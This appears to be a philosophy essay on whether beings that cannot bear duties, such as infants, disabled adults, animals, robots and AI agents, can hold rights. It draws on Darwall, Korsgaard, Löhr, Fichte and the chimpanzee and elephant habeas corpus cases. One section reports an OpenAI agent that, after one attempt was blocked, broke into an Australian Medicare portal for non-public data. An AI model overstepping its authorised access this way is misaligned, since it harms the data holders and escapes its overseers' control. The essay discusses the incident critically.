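Darwall set out the theory in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall’s Second Person Standpoint*, reconstruct it from his example of one person standing on another's foot. There are two ways of getting the offender to move. A whimper may be enough, if he sees that the other is in pain and thinks pain is bad. That reason would apply to him whoever was in pain and whether or not she had any authority over him. Alternatively, she can demand that he move, and Darwall's argument concerns what she then takes for granted:

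1. She has the authority to demand this. Otherwise she would be merely asking a favour or making a threat.
2. He can recognise the demand as valid and comply for that reason, not out of fear. Darwall calls this second-personal competence.
3. He is accountable if he stays where he is without an excuse, and he can hold himself to the demand as well as she can.
4. The demand must be one he could accept simply as a free and rational agent. In treating him as such an agent, she credits him with the same basic authority to make demands of her.

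Darwall argues that moral obligation is what members of the moral community have the authority to demand of one another, so this authority is part of the idea of an obligation. As Isern-Mas and Gomila point out, Darwall thinks it is wrong to stand on someone's foot even if she never protests. His account therefore covers people who are asleep or too shy to complain.

Ida's silence is different because she lacks the abilities needed to make a demand. According to Isern-Mas and Gomila, these include language, emotions, some self-control and an understanding of other people's minds. Her crying, like the whimper, gives the adults around her an excellent reason to feed her, but she isn't claiming anything from them.

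Yet the argument does less to exclude Ida than it seems to. Steps 2 and 3 are about the person who receives the demand, and they explain the plausible claim that nobody can owe a duty without being able to understand it. Under step 4, anyone competent to receive demands also has authority to make them, but this does not limit the authority to the competent. Darwall does base the authority on the dignity of free and rational persons, but that is a further claim, and the example of the foot does not establish it. It remains puzzling how Ida could have an authority she has no way of using.

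Isern-Mas and Gomila want a version of the theory for "flesh and blood" people, based on how we read one another's intentions and emotions face to face. They include in the moral community every agent capable of second-personal interaction. This could include a one-year-old who glares at the brother who took her toy, and possibly some dogs. But they also ground the legitimacy of norms in the demands people actually address to one another, whereas Darwall thinks a claim can be valid whatever people actually demand or accept. Their version therefore seems worse for someone who never protests.

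### Demanding on someone's behalf

Darwall replies that others can make the demand. He writes that the powers to release, forgive and seek compensation belong to the right-holder "or perhaps those who are authorized to act on her behalf". Besides such trustees, any member of the moral community has the standing to blame someone who neglects an infant.

Relying on the moral community preserves the duty itself. Darwall distinguishes directed obligations from "obligations period", which are requirements considered apart from anyone to whom we owe them. He argues that we need the second kind even if every duty begins as a directed one. Suppose you promised Ann and Ben incompatible things. You owe each of them what you promised, but the greater weight of one promise is not part of what you owe either person. To decide what to do, you have to ask what you are obligated to do, period. Feeding Ida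 can then be as strict an obligation as any, even if nobody owes it to her.

The problem is that mistreating Ida would not wrong Ida herself. If a nurse carelessly drops her, the nurse answers to the community, and Ida, like the rare bird, is only what the duty concerns. Whoever holds a claim can usually waive it, so the community might also be able to excuse the nurse from being careful.

Darwall's answer to the worry about waiving, according to the review of *The Second Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that the community's demands follow from principles that free and rational agents could accept or could not reasonably reject, rather than from whatever its members happen to want. Every such agent was once an infant and may one day have dementia, so each has a reason of her own to insist on protection for people in those conditions. But nobody who is choosing principles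 has ever been a dog or will be born with Nora's disability, so protection for dogs and Nora would apparently depend on whether someone who can choose also cares about them.

A trustee can make demands on Ida's behalf. Her guardian can sue the nurse in Ida's name, and the money then belongs to Ida. But it is unclear what authorises the guardian. An adult's lawyer is authorised by the client, and Ida has not authorised anybody. If the community authorises the guardian, it could also appoint a trustee for a church tower, yet we would not conclude that a firm that demolished the tower had wronged it. Unlike the tower, Ida can fare well or badly, and her trustee has to act for her good.

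The limits on a guardian's powers support this. Ida's mother can consent to an operation that Ida needs. But she can't release the nurse from the duty to be careful with Ida, as she could release a friend from a promise the friend had made to her, and it would be strange for her to forgive the nurse on Ida's behalf. These limits make sense if the mother is looking after a claim that Ida already has. If so, the claim does not come from anyone's ability to make demands, and Darwall's theory needs an exception for some of the people who most depend on such claims.

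Darwall's theory may be better at explaining why it matters to us that we can demand things. In *Value of Autonomy*, he draws on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote that "it is claiming that gives rights their special moral significance". Feinberg was thinking of people who look one another in the eye and feel they are anyone's equal. Ida and Nora do not have that experience, but they could still have a claim.

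Recognition can also occur without the authority to make demands. Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, accepts that making a demand of someone requires recognition on both sides, but denies the converse. He cites a passage in the *Phenomenology* in which a wrongdoer confesses to the person condemning him. On Stern's reading, the wrongdoer expects the other to admit that he is just as bad and has no business judging anyone. When the other does so, they recognise each other as fellow sinners, and neither claims authority over the other. Both men can return recognition, so the example does not settle what we can owe Ida, but it does show that someone who thinks she has no authority to make demands need not deny her recognition.

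### Lawgivers and those whom the law protects

Immanuel Kant thought our apparent duties to animals were really duties to ourselves. In his view, a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work weakens his own sympathy, which he needs in dealing with people, but he does not wrong the dog. Kant believed this because he thought moral law comes from rational beings who bind themselves and one another, and a dog has no part in making that law.

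The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea of lawgiving but rejects his conclusion about dogs. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she separates who makes the moral law from whom it protects. When a woman looks for food, warmth or company, she treats getting them as worthwhile and as something other people should respect. Yet these things are good because they are good *for her*, and mostly because she is an animal with needs, not because she can reason. If that is enough to make her own good count, consistency requires her to count the good of any creature for whom things can go well or badly. The law she makes therefore protects a dog even though the dog had no part in making it.

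Someone could object that people also make laws about church towers. Korsgaard can reply that a tower has no good of its own, so we protect it for the sake of people who value it, whereas we protect the dog for its own sake. If owing a duty to someone means being under her authority, we still don't owe this duty *to* the dog, since the authority remains with the human lawgivers. In a weaker sense, owing a duty to someone requires only that her good grounds the duty and that she is the one we fail if we break it. We do owe the dog something in this sense, which seems to be what people have in mind when they say that a man wronged his dog by letting it starve.

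Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, use Korsgaard's account of reciprocal lawgiving to argue that AI cannot take part in it. In her example, you can hold someone to French law only if she is subject to it, and by citing it you accept that it binds you too. Similarly, a shop owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must concede that she would owe applicants the same if she worked at the bank. Brand and Nannini infer that both parties must share reasons and be alike enough to exchange roles. They say AI will never be enough like us, because machines don't justify their actions by moral norms as people do, and don't face death or insecurity. In their view, the moral value of explainable AI is that it lets the bank's employee give the applicant real reasons, not just the excuse that the AI said so.

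Ida couldn't exchange roles with a bank employee either. Brand and Nannini acknowledge in a footnote that Korsgaard is right about this, and that reciprocal lawgiving does not work for children or animals. They set such cases aside because, they say, AI always takes the place of a fully rational human, such as a loan officer. That is a good reason to want a human to answer for the bank's decisions, but it gives little reason to think that nobody could owe an AI system anything, since what a being is owed hardly depends on its job. Ryan, the companion robot outside Denver, was also not standing in for an official.

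If Korsgaard is right, moral law could protect a machine even if the machine cannot make moral law. Brand and Nannini's remark about vulnerability is more relevant, because there is nothing to protect if nothing can go badly for the machine. It is reasonable to think that nothing can go badly for a loan-scoring system, but showing that this must be true of every machine anyone will ever build would take a further argument.

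### What a robot might be entitled to in joint action

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, considers the small entitlements that arise when people do things together. He leaves aside human and civil rights, and the question of whether anything can go badly for a robot. If Anita and Arnold are making soup and she puts in too much salt, she owes him an apology or an excuse. If they are playing chess, he isn't entitled to move his king two squares. These are directed duties, and Löhr argues that they can hold between people and robots that feel nothing.

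Löhr first imagines an Anita who behaves normally but has no conscious experience. When Arnold turns up late to help her build a house, it still seems right that she may criticise him. Löhr then supposes that this Anita is a robot. Criticising a partner lets him know on what terms we will go on cooperating, praising him encourages him, and apologising to him signals that we will do better. If criticism, praise and apology serve the same functions with a robot, Löhr sees no reason to think that we misapply these words or are wrong to ascribe the entitlements they presuppose.

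This holds only for what Löhr calls a cooperob, a robot that can assess criticism, state its own conditions and refuse to continue. He admits that such robots may not exist yet. In one of his examples, a man keeps pushing a household robot, which remembers his face and declines to make him a sandwich until he shows remorse.

Here the apology serves to get the robot to make the sandwich. If a technician deleted the robot's memory of the pushing before John apologised, the robot would make the sandwich anyway. The apology would then serve no purpose, and on Löhr's reasoning it is hard to see why John would still owe one. But if John had pushed his grandmother and she had forgotten it by the evening, he would still owe her an apology. Löhr identifies something apologies do for people who work together, but this doesn't explain why we sometimes owe them.

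Thompson's account suggests a way to keep what is right in Löhr's argument. Thompson notes that directed duties also exist in law, etiquette and games, always relative to the rules in question. A chess robot may well be entitled, under the rules of chess, to an opponent who moves his king one square at a time, but nothing follows about what morality requires us to do for the robot. Löhr would probably accept this, since he says his cooperobs have no right not to be harmed and their owners may switch them off.

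### One abandoned task

In one of Löhr's examples, Arnold breaks off a hike with Anita without telling her. A similar case with different partners shows that it matters who is left behind. Elin is moving sheep to a lower field. Halfway through, she loses interest and drives home without a word.

Suppose first that her colleague Joe is holding the gate and has got very wet. She should have told him, and she now owes him an explanation and probably an apology. Joe could have released her by saying he would manage alone, and he can forgive her the next day.

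Suppose that her partner is a sheepdog, which stays on the hill holding the flock together because nobody has called it off. An explanation would be no use to the dog, which needs someone to come back and take it somewhere warm. Löhr says that he may have an obligation not to torture puppies but doesn't owe this to anyone in particular. That seems to conflict with what he says about cooperobs, because a sheepdog meets much of his standard. It changes what it does in response to praise and correction, and it may stop working for a handler who treats it badly, though it cannot judge whether a criticism is fair. It also suffers when it is left in the rain. If Elin has let down any non-human in these examples, it is surely the dog.

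On Löhr's view, if the robot were an ordinary one, Elin would at most owe something to the company that lent it to her, such as returning it undamaged. A cooperob would object the next morning and might refuse to work with her again. Löhr thinks it would be entitled to do so, and he points out that telling it in advance helps to prevent it from getting lost. This is true, but its owner would bear that loss, and the cooperob would be no worse off if Elin never explained herself.

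Elin might owe her partner two things. The first is an explanation, which makes sense for a partner who can understand it and decide whether to accept it. The second is not to leave the partner out in the cold, which matters if the partner can suffer. She owes Joe both, the dog only the second, and the cooperob at most the first. If Nora's brother left her alone at a concert, an explanation might mean nothing to her, but she would be frightened and he would have let her down.

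### Whether such an agent can owe anything

Darwall's conditions of competence and accountability apply directly to anyone who is supposed to owe a duty. Neither Ida nor the sheepdog owes anyone a duty, even though Elin scolds the dog. It is harder to say whether corporations and AI agents can owe duties, and a recent case involved both.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his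 appearance before a parliamentary inquiry with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company said its agent had not accessed any personal health records.

Much of Kwon's apology was for OpenAI's slowness in reporting the breach, which was the company's own failure rather than the agent's. For the breach itself, he promised closer monitoring while the company trains new models. In Strawson's terms, the company took the objective attitude towards its agent, as something to manage and train, while the politicians took the participant attitude towards the company. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

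On Darwall's account, whether the agent itself could have owed it to anyone to stay out depends on two abilities. It must have been able to stop because someone with the authority to forbid the break-in had done so, and to hold itself to that when nobody was checking. When one way in was closed, the agent looked for another, but this does not rule out a duty, since burglars do the same and are still answerable. A single break-in is not enough to establish whether the agent had either ability.

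OpenAI has no experiences apart from those of the people in it, yet nobody at the hearing seems to have doubted that it had owed Australia a prompt warning. It could send someone to answer questions and change its procedures in response to criticism, and a court could make it pay. So an institution, at least, can owe duties without having feelings of its own. To owe duties, an AI agent would need comparable abilities of its own and something to lose.

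Until agents have these, it would be a mistake to hold them responsible in place of the companies that run them. Löhr thinks the company need not answer for a robot that oversalts the soup, but he agrees that a robot's owner remains responsible if it breaks other people's property. People who cook with a robot can correct it as they go, and they know the risks they have accepted. The Australian government, by contrast, had never agreed to do anything with OpenAI's agent.

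A later agent might pass Darwall's tests and still have no good of its own. It would then have duties to people who owed it nothing, or at most an occasional explanation. Ida is in the opposite position, since people owe her a great deal and she owes them nothing.

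## Whether a being that can bear no duties can hold rights

Some philosophers and judges argue that no one can be in Ida's position, with claims on others and no duties to them.

1. Rights exist only among parties who bind one another, so whoever holds a right also bears duties.
2. A being can bear duties only if it can understand them and act on them.
3. Ida can do neither.
4. So Ida has no rights.

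Few people would dispute steps 2 and 3, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 1, which does not follow from Hohfeld's correlativity. By Hohfeld's definition, *x* has a claim against *y* exactly when *y* owes *x* a duty. Step 1 adds that anyone who has a claim must also owe someone a duty. Suppose a world contains only Ida and her mother, and the mother owes Ida food but Ida owes nobody anything. Ida has a claim against her mother, as Hohfeld's definition requires, but she has no duties, so step 1 is false in that world. Anyone who believes step 1 therefore needs a separate argument for it.

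### Fichte on the neighbour who stops recognising you

Fichte offers one in §4 of the *Foundations*, after deriving mutual recognition from the summons. Suppose Lena and Karl are neighboring farmers who share a spring. For years each has left the other enough water, and each has come to know the other as free and rational. One morning Karl diverts the whole stream onto his own land. His voice and walk are the same as ever, so Lena has to ascribe the act to the man she knows. But she had recognized him as rational because he respected her freedom, and this act shows no such respect. She can now ascribe reason to him only as something contingent. Until he treats her as free again, she may treat him as "a merely sensible being", in effect a physical obstacle to getting water.

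In Fichte's view, Lena is appealing to a rule that binds both her and Karl, not simply using her strength, and she invites him to judge the case with her. Since Karl had taken her to be free, he should, to be consistent, approve of what she does. Fichte says Karl's obligation not to resist her comes from "the law of thought", not from morality. Karl would find this argument hard to answer, because he can complain about Lena only by invoking the rule he has just broken.

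But Karl loses his standing because he contradicts himself, and Ida has not contradicted herself, since she never recognised anyone. Excluding her would require Fichte's other claim, that right is a relation between rational beings who act on one another. He uses this claim to deny that there are relations of right with animals or land. He says that any scruples a man has about using an animal concern his own spiritual condition, not harm to the animal. Similarly, he says we can have duties of conscience concerning the memory of the dead, but they have no rights against us. He counted children as protected because of their human bodies, but this definition of right does not explain why a human body should be enough.

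For Fichte, a being outside the sphere of right lacks only enforceable claims, and what people morally owe it is a further question. Right must work even if nobody has a good will, so only physical force backs it. The law of right only permits things, and morality often forbids someone to use a right he has. Lena, for example, might be morally bound to talk to Karl before she drags him away from the ditch.

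Hegel draws the boundary differently. Lawrenz, in *Hegel, Recognition and Rights*, cites Hegel's statement that children are free in themselves and are not the property of their parents or anyone else. Society recognises them explicitly when they come of age, but on Lawrenz's reading they have a right to that recognition from birth. This protects Ida before she can recognise anyone. It is less clear whether it protects Nora, who will never come of age in the relevant sense.

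Ware sets out the objections Darwall made to Fichte's argument in 2005. Fichte holds that only a person's free decision to live with others binds him to the principle of right, and that someone who will not limit himself can leave human society. Darwall asks why people could not then form separate communities that owe outsiders nothing, or agree to recognise one another for a year at a time. He thinks the most significant problem is that a voluntary commitment binds nobody unless a prior norm requires people to keep their commitments. He also objects that treating someone *as* a rational being already assumes that rational beings can be mistreated. If so, recognition responds to a dignity the other person already has rather than conferring it.

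Ware replies that the choice to live together only activates the principle of right, whose force comes from consistency, since whoever wants a community of free people must also want what makes it possible. This reply deals fairly well with the one-year agreement but not with outsiders. Ware doubts that a community that violated every outsider's rights could maintain the principle of right among its own members, but the citizens of slaveholding republics maintained it among themselves for generations.

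Darwall therefore seems right that Karl keeps his dignity even while he steals the water. Lena may stop him, but she may not treat him as a thing. But Darwall bases this dignity on the capacity for moral action, so his correction protects people who could reciprocate and refuse to, such as prisoners and enemies. It adds no protection for Ida and Nora.

### Control over a duty, and a stake in it

Whether Ida can hold a right depends partly on what it means to hold one. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared the right-holder to a small-scale sovereign, who can waive the duty, insist on it, or decide whether to seek compensation after a breach. Darwall takes a similar view in 3:AM's *From the Second Person*, where he explains moral rights as what moral agents have the authority to claim or demand from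 one another.

In 1955 Hart accepted the consequence for infants, writing that it is wrong to ill-treat babies and animals but that we should not say they have a right to proper treatment. He later allowed that representatives could exercise a child's legal powers for her. The will theory still differs from step 1, because it requires right-holders to have control but does not require them to bear duties. An absolute monarch, for example, might be able to release his subjects from their debts to him and owe nobody anything. The two views exclude the same infants only because waiving a duty and bearing one take similar abilities.

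On the interest theory, a right protects some aspect of its holder's good. In Joseph Raz's standard version, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone has a right if an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Ida's need for food is such a reason, so she has a right to it.

Each theory has a familiar difficulty. A woman cannot validly consent to become a slave, so nobody has the power to waive the duty not to enslave her. On a strict will theory she would have no right against slavery, which is hard to accept when she has a right that her neighbour keep off her lawn. The interest theory has trouble with promises. If Ann promises Ben that she will look after his elderly mother, the mother benefits, but Ben seems to hold the right. An interest theorist can reply that Ben has an interest in Ann's keeping her word to him, though this makes the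 theory less simple.

Even competent adults rarely control every part of their rights. Darwall prefers Fichte's account of right to Kant's because Kant defines a right as an authorisation to use coercion, which leaves out the duty owed to the right-holder. Pauer-Studer (2014), in *Contractualism and the Second-Person Moral Standpoint*, replies that Kant reserves coercion for the state, so citizens hold coercive rights against one another but may not enforce them themselves. If a healthy adult can hold a right that only officials may enforce, it is less strange that an infant can hold one that others must enforce for her. But an adult can usually choose whether to call the officials, and Ida cannot.

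The two theories treat the six cases very differently.

| Case | Will theory | Interest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No rights, or only rights that others exercise for her | Rights |
| Adult with a profound cognitive disability | Rights over whatever she can decide, and perhaps others through a representative | Rights |
| Dog | No rights | Rights, if its good matters for its own sake |
| Corporation | Rights, which its officers exercise | Rights only by a special provision, or through its members' interests |
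| Companion robot | No rights | No rights, unless things can go well or badly for it |
| Language-model agent | Rights, if it can really decide whether to insist on a duty | Disputed, because its interests are disputed |

A company shows the contrast most clearly. The will theory covers it easily because its board can vote to waive a debt. But a company has no well-being that matters for its own sake, so Raz had to add a clause that admits artificial persons. A capable language-model agent might one day resemble a company, able to manage claims that protect no interests of its own, whereas Ida has many interests to protect but cannot manage claims.

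The word "right" may cover both controlling other people's duties and being owed them. If so, a will theorist who denies that Ida has rights means only that she cannot control other people's duties. Nobody disputes that, and it does not show that the duties are not owed to her.

### Claiming, and beings of the same kind

In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), Joel Feinberg imagined a town called Nowheresville. Its people are kind and do their duty, but they have no concept of being owed something by another person. If a shopkeeper cheats a customer, the customer may be sorry to lose the money but does not think she can complain. Feinberg argued that people who cannot claim anything lack a basis for self-respect. A reader might conclude that rights belong only to those who can claim them.

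Feinberg himself concluded otherwise, arguing in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests. Someone must be able to speak for a right-holder, which is impossible if it has no interests to speak for. The right-holder must also be able to benefit in its own person. A lawyer can therefore claim an inheritance for Ida, and a trustee can claim food for a dog out of money left for its care, but nobody can claim anything for a boulder in the same sense. On this view, a practice of claiming has to exist, but a right-holder does not have to take part in it.

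The American philosopher Carl Cohen defended experiments on animals in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), an article for doctors. He argued that rights arise only among beings who can make moral claims against one another, and that right-holders must be able to grasp rules of duty that govern everyone, including themselves. In his view, a rat has no rights because it cannot see that its own interest conflicts with what is right. Cohen still accepted that we have obligations to animals, such as an obligation not to be cruel, but he denied that these come from any rights the animals hold.

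Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) is the best-known defence of the view that a being that can bear no duties can hold rights. Regan distinguishes moral agents, who can act for moral reasons, from moral patients, who cannot but whom agents can still wrong. Infants and many animals are moral patients. Like agents, each is the subject of a life, with perceptions, wishes, memories and a welfare of its own that matters to it. Regan argues that this is enough to give each of them a value that does not depend on its usefulness, and a right not to be used merely as a means to other people's benefit. On his view, an experiment that kills a healthy dog is wrong even if it saves several people.

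Cohen later objected to Regan's view with the example of a lion that kills a baby zebra. If the zebra had a right to live, he argued, we would have to defend it, which seems absurd. Regan's distinction answers at least part of this objection, because only a moral agent can violate a right. The lion is not one, so it does the zebra no wrong. That does not fully explain why we need not help the zebra, since the lion would not wrong a toddler either, yet most people would save her. Perhaps we owe the toddler help for further reasons, such as her place in our community. If so, those reasons explain the difference between the two cases, and the zebra may still have a right not to be killed by hunters.

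Cohen knew that his test also seemed to exclude people like Ida and Nora. He answered that the test was never meant for individuals, because "the issue is one of kind." In his view, human beings, unlike rats, are the kind of creature that makes moral claims, so someone whom a disability prevents from making them is still a member of the moral community.

Cohen needs a reason for choosing the species as the relevant kind, because Nora is also a primate, a mammal and a creature with feelings. Each of these kinds includes human beings, so each has some members who can make moral claims. In a 2004 article on Cohen's argument, the philosopher Nathan Nobis points out that if an individual can have a status because more capable members of its kind have it, a chimpanzee can have it too, as a fellow primate. The ability to make claims can't be Cohen's reason for choosing the species, because Nora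 lacks that ability.

Another objection to his view involves an imaginary chimpanzee that learns to keep promises and to object when people break theirs. It would be odd to say that this chimpanzee has no rights because other chimpanzees can do neither. But if its own abilities count in its favour, it is hard to see why Nora's lack of them should not count against her on the same theory.

Cohen's defender could say that rules have to be general. Every citizen over eighteen can vote, for example, including the foolish ones, because examining voters one by one would be unworkable and open to abuse. This is a sensible reason for a simple legal rule, but it would mean that Nora is protected from painful experiments only because sorting people is difficult. It is more natural to think that such an experiment would wrong her because of what it would do to her.

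### A chimpanzee and an elephant in court

The argument reached American judges through the Nonhuman Rights Project, an organisation that asks courts to recognise some animals as legal persons. It usually uses habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a detained person make whoever is holding her show a judge that the detention is lawful.

One of the Nonhuman Rights Project's first clients was Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, the organisation asked the court to extend the common-law meaning of "person" to him, and it submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware and autonomous. Peters (2014), writing for a unanimous appeal court, notes that the organisation did not accuse the owners of breaking any animal law or ask the court to improve Tommy's conditions.

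Peters based her decision partly on finding no case in which a court had granted the writ for an animal. She also drew on articles by the law professor Richard Cupp, writing that society grants rights in exchange for its members' express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities, an idea she traced to the social contract. Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer in law for what they do, and in her view this made it inappropriate to give them the legal rights of human beings. She reasoned that corporations can hold legal rights because they also bear legal duties.

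Part of Peters's reasoning repeats the confusion about correlativity. She says that case law has always recognised the "correlative rights and duties" that attach to legal personhood, by which she means that Tommy would need duties of his own. In Hohfeld's sense, the correlative of Tommy's right would be his owners' duty to let him go. Peters also quotes a law dictionary, which cites the jurist John Salmond as saying that a person is any being capable of "rights and duties". The dictionary had misquoted Salmond, who wrote "rights or duties". On that wording, Tommy's lack of duties would not have mattered.

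In a footnote, Peters deals with human beings who cannot bear duties. Some people are less able to do so than others, she says, but human beings *collectively* have this ability, and nothing in the decision limits anyone's human rights. This is Cohen's appeal to kinds, and it has the same weakness. It also fits badly with the contract, since people who exchange promises do so as individuals, and Ida has promised nothing.

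In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Tommy's lawyer, Steven Wise, called the court's grounds unprecedented. In a later filing, the Nonhuman Rights Project read the decision as requiring every legal person, for any purpose, to bear duties. The decision soon affected other cases. In 2015 a trial judge, Barbara Jaffe, considered the case of Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at Stony Brook University. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, she found that the Nonhuman Rights Project had standing but that the earlier ruling bound her.

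In 2017 another New York appeal court considered the comparison with infants and replied that infants and comatose patients are still members of the human community. When the state's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018, Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but criticised the lower court's reasoning. He wrote that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody would think it improper to seek a writ of habeas corpus for one's baby or for a parent with dementia. He thought it arguable that a chimpanzee is not a person, but he had no doubt that it is not merely a thing.

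A group of philosophers had submitted a brief in the chimpanzee litigation, later published as *Chimpanzee Rights: The Philosophers' Brief*, which argued that the judges had misunderstood the social contract. For Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, the contract can turn persons into citizens with new duties, but those who make it are already persons. This is a good reply to Peters's use of the tradition, though it leaves open whether a chimpanzee is a person to begin with. The brief therefore also argued that chimpanzees are autonomous and belong to communities with human beings.

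The same court considered the case of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore, 2022). The zoo housed her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project accepted that she could not safely go free and asked for her transfer to a sanctuary. The zoo's chief veterinarian warned that moving her would cause substantial stress. Nobody disputed that elephants are intelligent, have long memories and can feel empathy.

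Chief Judge DiFiore rejected the petition for a majority of five judges, by the count in Russell and Mann's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022). She gave several reasons that do not fit together well. One is that animals cannot bear duties, "neither individually nor collectively". Another is that the writ of habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human. If being human is enough, the capacity for duties is not required. That capacity is not sufficient for this particular right either, since DiFiore herself observes that companies, which can bear duties, have no access to habeas corpus because nobody can hold them in custody. Nor is it necessary, since infants have access to the writ but cannot bear duties.

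Her other reasons do not depend on reciprocity and are stronger. A transfer to another enclosure is not the release that the writ normally provides. Judges would also need a standard for deciding which species qualify, who may sue for them and which confinements are unjust. A ruling for Happy could unsettle farming, medical research and the keeping of pets. These are reasons for leaving the matter to legislators, and someone who thinks Happy has a moral right to better treatment could accept all of them.

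Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. As DiFiore reports, they appealed to courts' historical use of the writ for enslaved people and for abused women and children, before the law properly acknowledged those people's rights. She called the comparison odious. Even without that comparison, the history supports the narrower point that judges have sometimes granted the writ before working out the detained person's legal status. Wilson proposed weighing the value of the confinement to Happy, the zoo and society against the value of releasing her. DiFiore objected that the writ concerns whether a detention is lawful, not where someone would be better off. Rivera wrote that a gilded cage is still a cage. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Statement on New York Court of Appeals Decision* (2022) linked both dissents to Fahey's earlier opinion.

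Philosophers took part again, and the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022) lists Martha Nussbaum, Christine Korsgaard and a group led by Gary Comstock among those who submitted briefs. Nussbaum's approach starts from what an animal needs to live a life characteristic of its species, and Korsgaard's starts from the fact that things can be good or bad for the animal. Neither approach requires the animal to give anything in return.

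The Supreme Court of Colorado decided a similar case in January 2025. The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked for five elephants to be moved from a zoo in Colorado Springs to a sanctuary, and the justices unanimously refused. They said the outcome depended on whether an elephant is a "person" under the state's habeas corpus statute, not on their regard for the elephants. They held that an elephant is not a person under the statute, however sophisticated its mind. This reasoning is narrower and safer than Peters's because it requires no claim about why anyone has rights.

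### Legal personhood in pieces

Judges in these cases tended to treat personhood as all or nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes Jaffe's remark in the Hercules and Leo case that there is no "in-between" position. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki rejects this view in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). He argues that legal personhood is a bundle of separable elements, which he calls incidents, and that a being is a legal person if it has enough of them.

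Passive incidents, which require nothing of their holder, include protection of life and bodily liberty, the ability to own property, protection from being owned, and standing to sue through a representative. Active incidents, which require some competence, include the power to make contracts and wills, and liability for crimes and other wrongs.

Ida and Nora both hold ordinary legal positions. Ida has nearly all the passive incidents and none of the active ones. She can inherit a house, and her guardian can sue a nurse who injures her, but she can't sell the house or be held criminally responsible. She will acquire the active incidents gradually over about eighteen years. Nora has the same passive incidents, and how many active ones she has depends on the law where she lives and on the help she gets in making decisions. The 2006 United Nations convention on disability urges states to provide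 such help instead of simply transferring decisions to a guardian.

The bundle also shows why rights are not a reward for bearing duties. The law of the American slave states placed duties on enslaved people, since it punished them for crimes. It also let others own them and denied them almost every protection, so they had active burdens without the passive incidents that Ida has. If bearing duties gave people rights, enslaved people would have had a stronger legal claim to rights than any infant.

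Kurki accepts the interest theory of rights, so he thinks animals can already hold some legal rights without being legal persons. New York forbids people to torture animals, abandon them in public places or transport them by rail without regular rest, and Peters cites these laws as proof that Tommy was not defenceless. On an interest theory, such duties may be owed to the animals. But Tommy's owners could still sell him, and if they mistreated him, he could not sue them through a representative. Someone who wanted to help him could try to secure one of these incidents of legal personhood, protection from sale or the ability to sue, without asking a court to declare him a person for all purposes. Anyone who shared DiFiore's worry about the end of pet ownership would then need a separate argument for each incident.

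A corporation has most of the incidents of legal personhood, including the power to make contracts, liability for its wrongs and ownership of property. It lacks bodily liberty, and people can buy and sell it through its shares. The law gives it these incidents because they are useful to human beings, and could take them away for the same reason. The same might be true of an AI system whose makers wanted it to hold money and pay for the damage it caused. Kurki distinguishes three reasons for giving AI systems legal personhood: the system might matter for its own sake, someone might want to hold it responsible, or it might be useful in commerce. Each reason justifies different incidents. A trading program would need the power to make contracts and some assets that creditors could reach, but it would not need protection from pain.

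Alexander and colleagues think the choice is less flexible. In their view, the law contains two mutually exclusive kinds of person. Fictional persons, such as companies, are organisational devices that the law creates and can dissolve. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not the law acknowledges them, and their rights rest on facts about their nature. The United Nations calls official acknowledgment of a non-fictional person "legal identity", and it normally comes through birth registration. In international law and most countries, this identity brings rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

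This distinction clarifies some cases that writers on AI often cite. According to Alexander and colleagues, a court that hears a case "against" a ship or some casks of wine gains authority over their owner, even if the owner is unknown, and does not treat the objects as persons. Where a river has legal personhood, they say, the person is strictly an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature could abolish that organisation and the river would still exist. Neither precedent therefore shows that the law has found standing in a non-human thing itself.

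They add that treating every future AI system as an object may strain the law. People might want to marry their companion robots or leave them money, which they cannot do with an object. This shows that people may want the law to change, but it is weak evidence about the robots. Ryan's residents could grow fond enough of it to put it in their wills even if nothing ever went well or badly for Ryan. A fictional person could handle the inheritance, as a foundation already looks after a building. Legal identity, as Alexander and colleagues define it, would be appropriate only if the robot had a nature of its own for the law to acknowledge, and people's affection for the robot does not establish that.

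Some American states have already answered no. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water, among other things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

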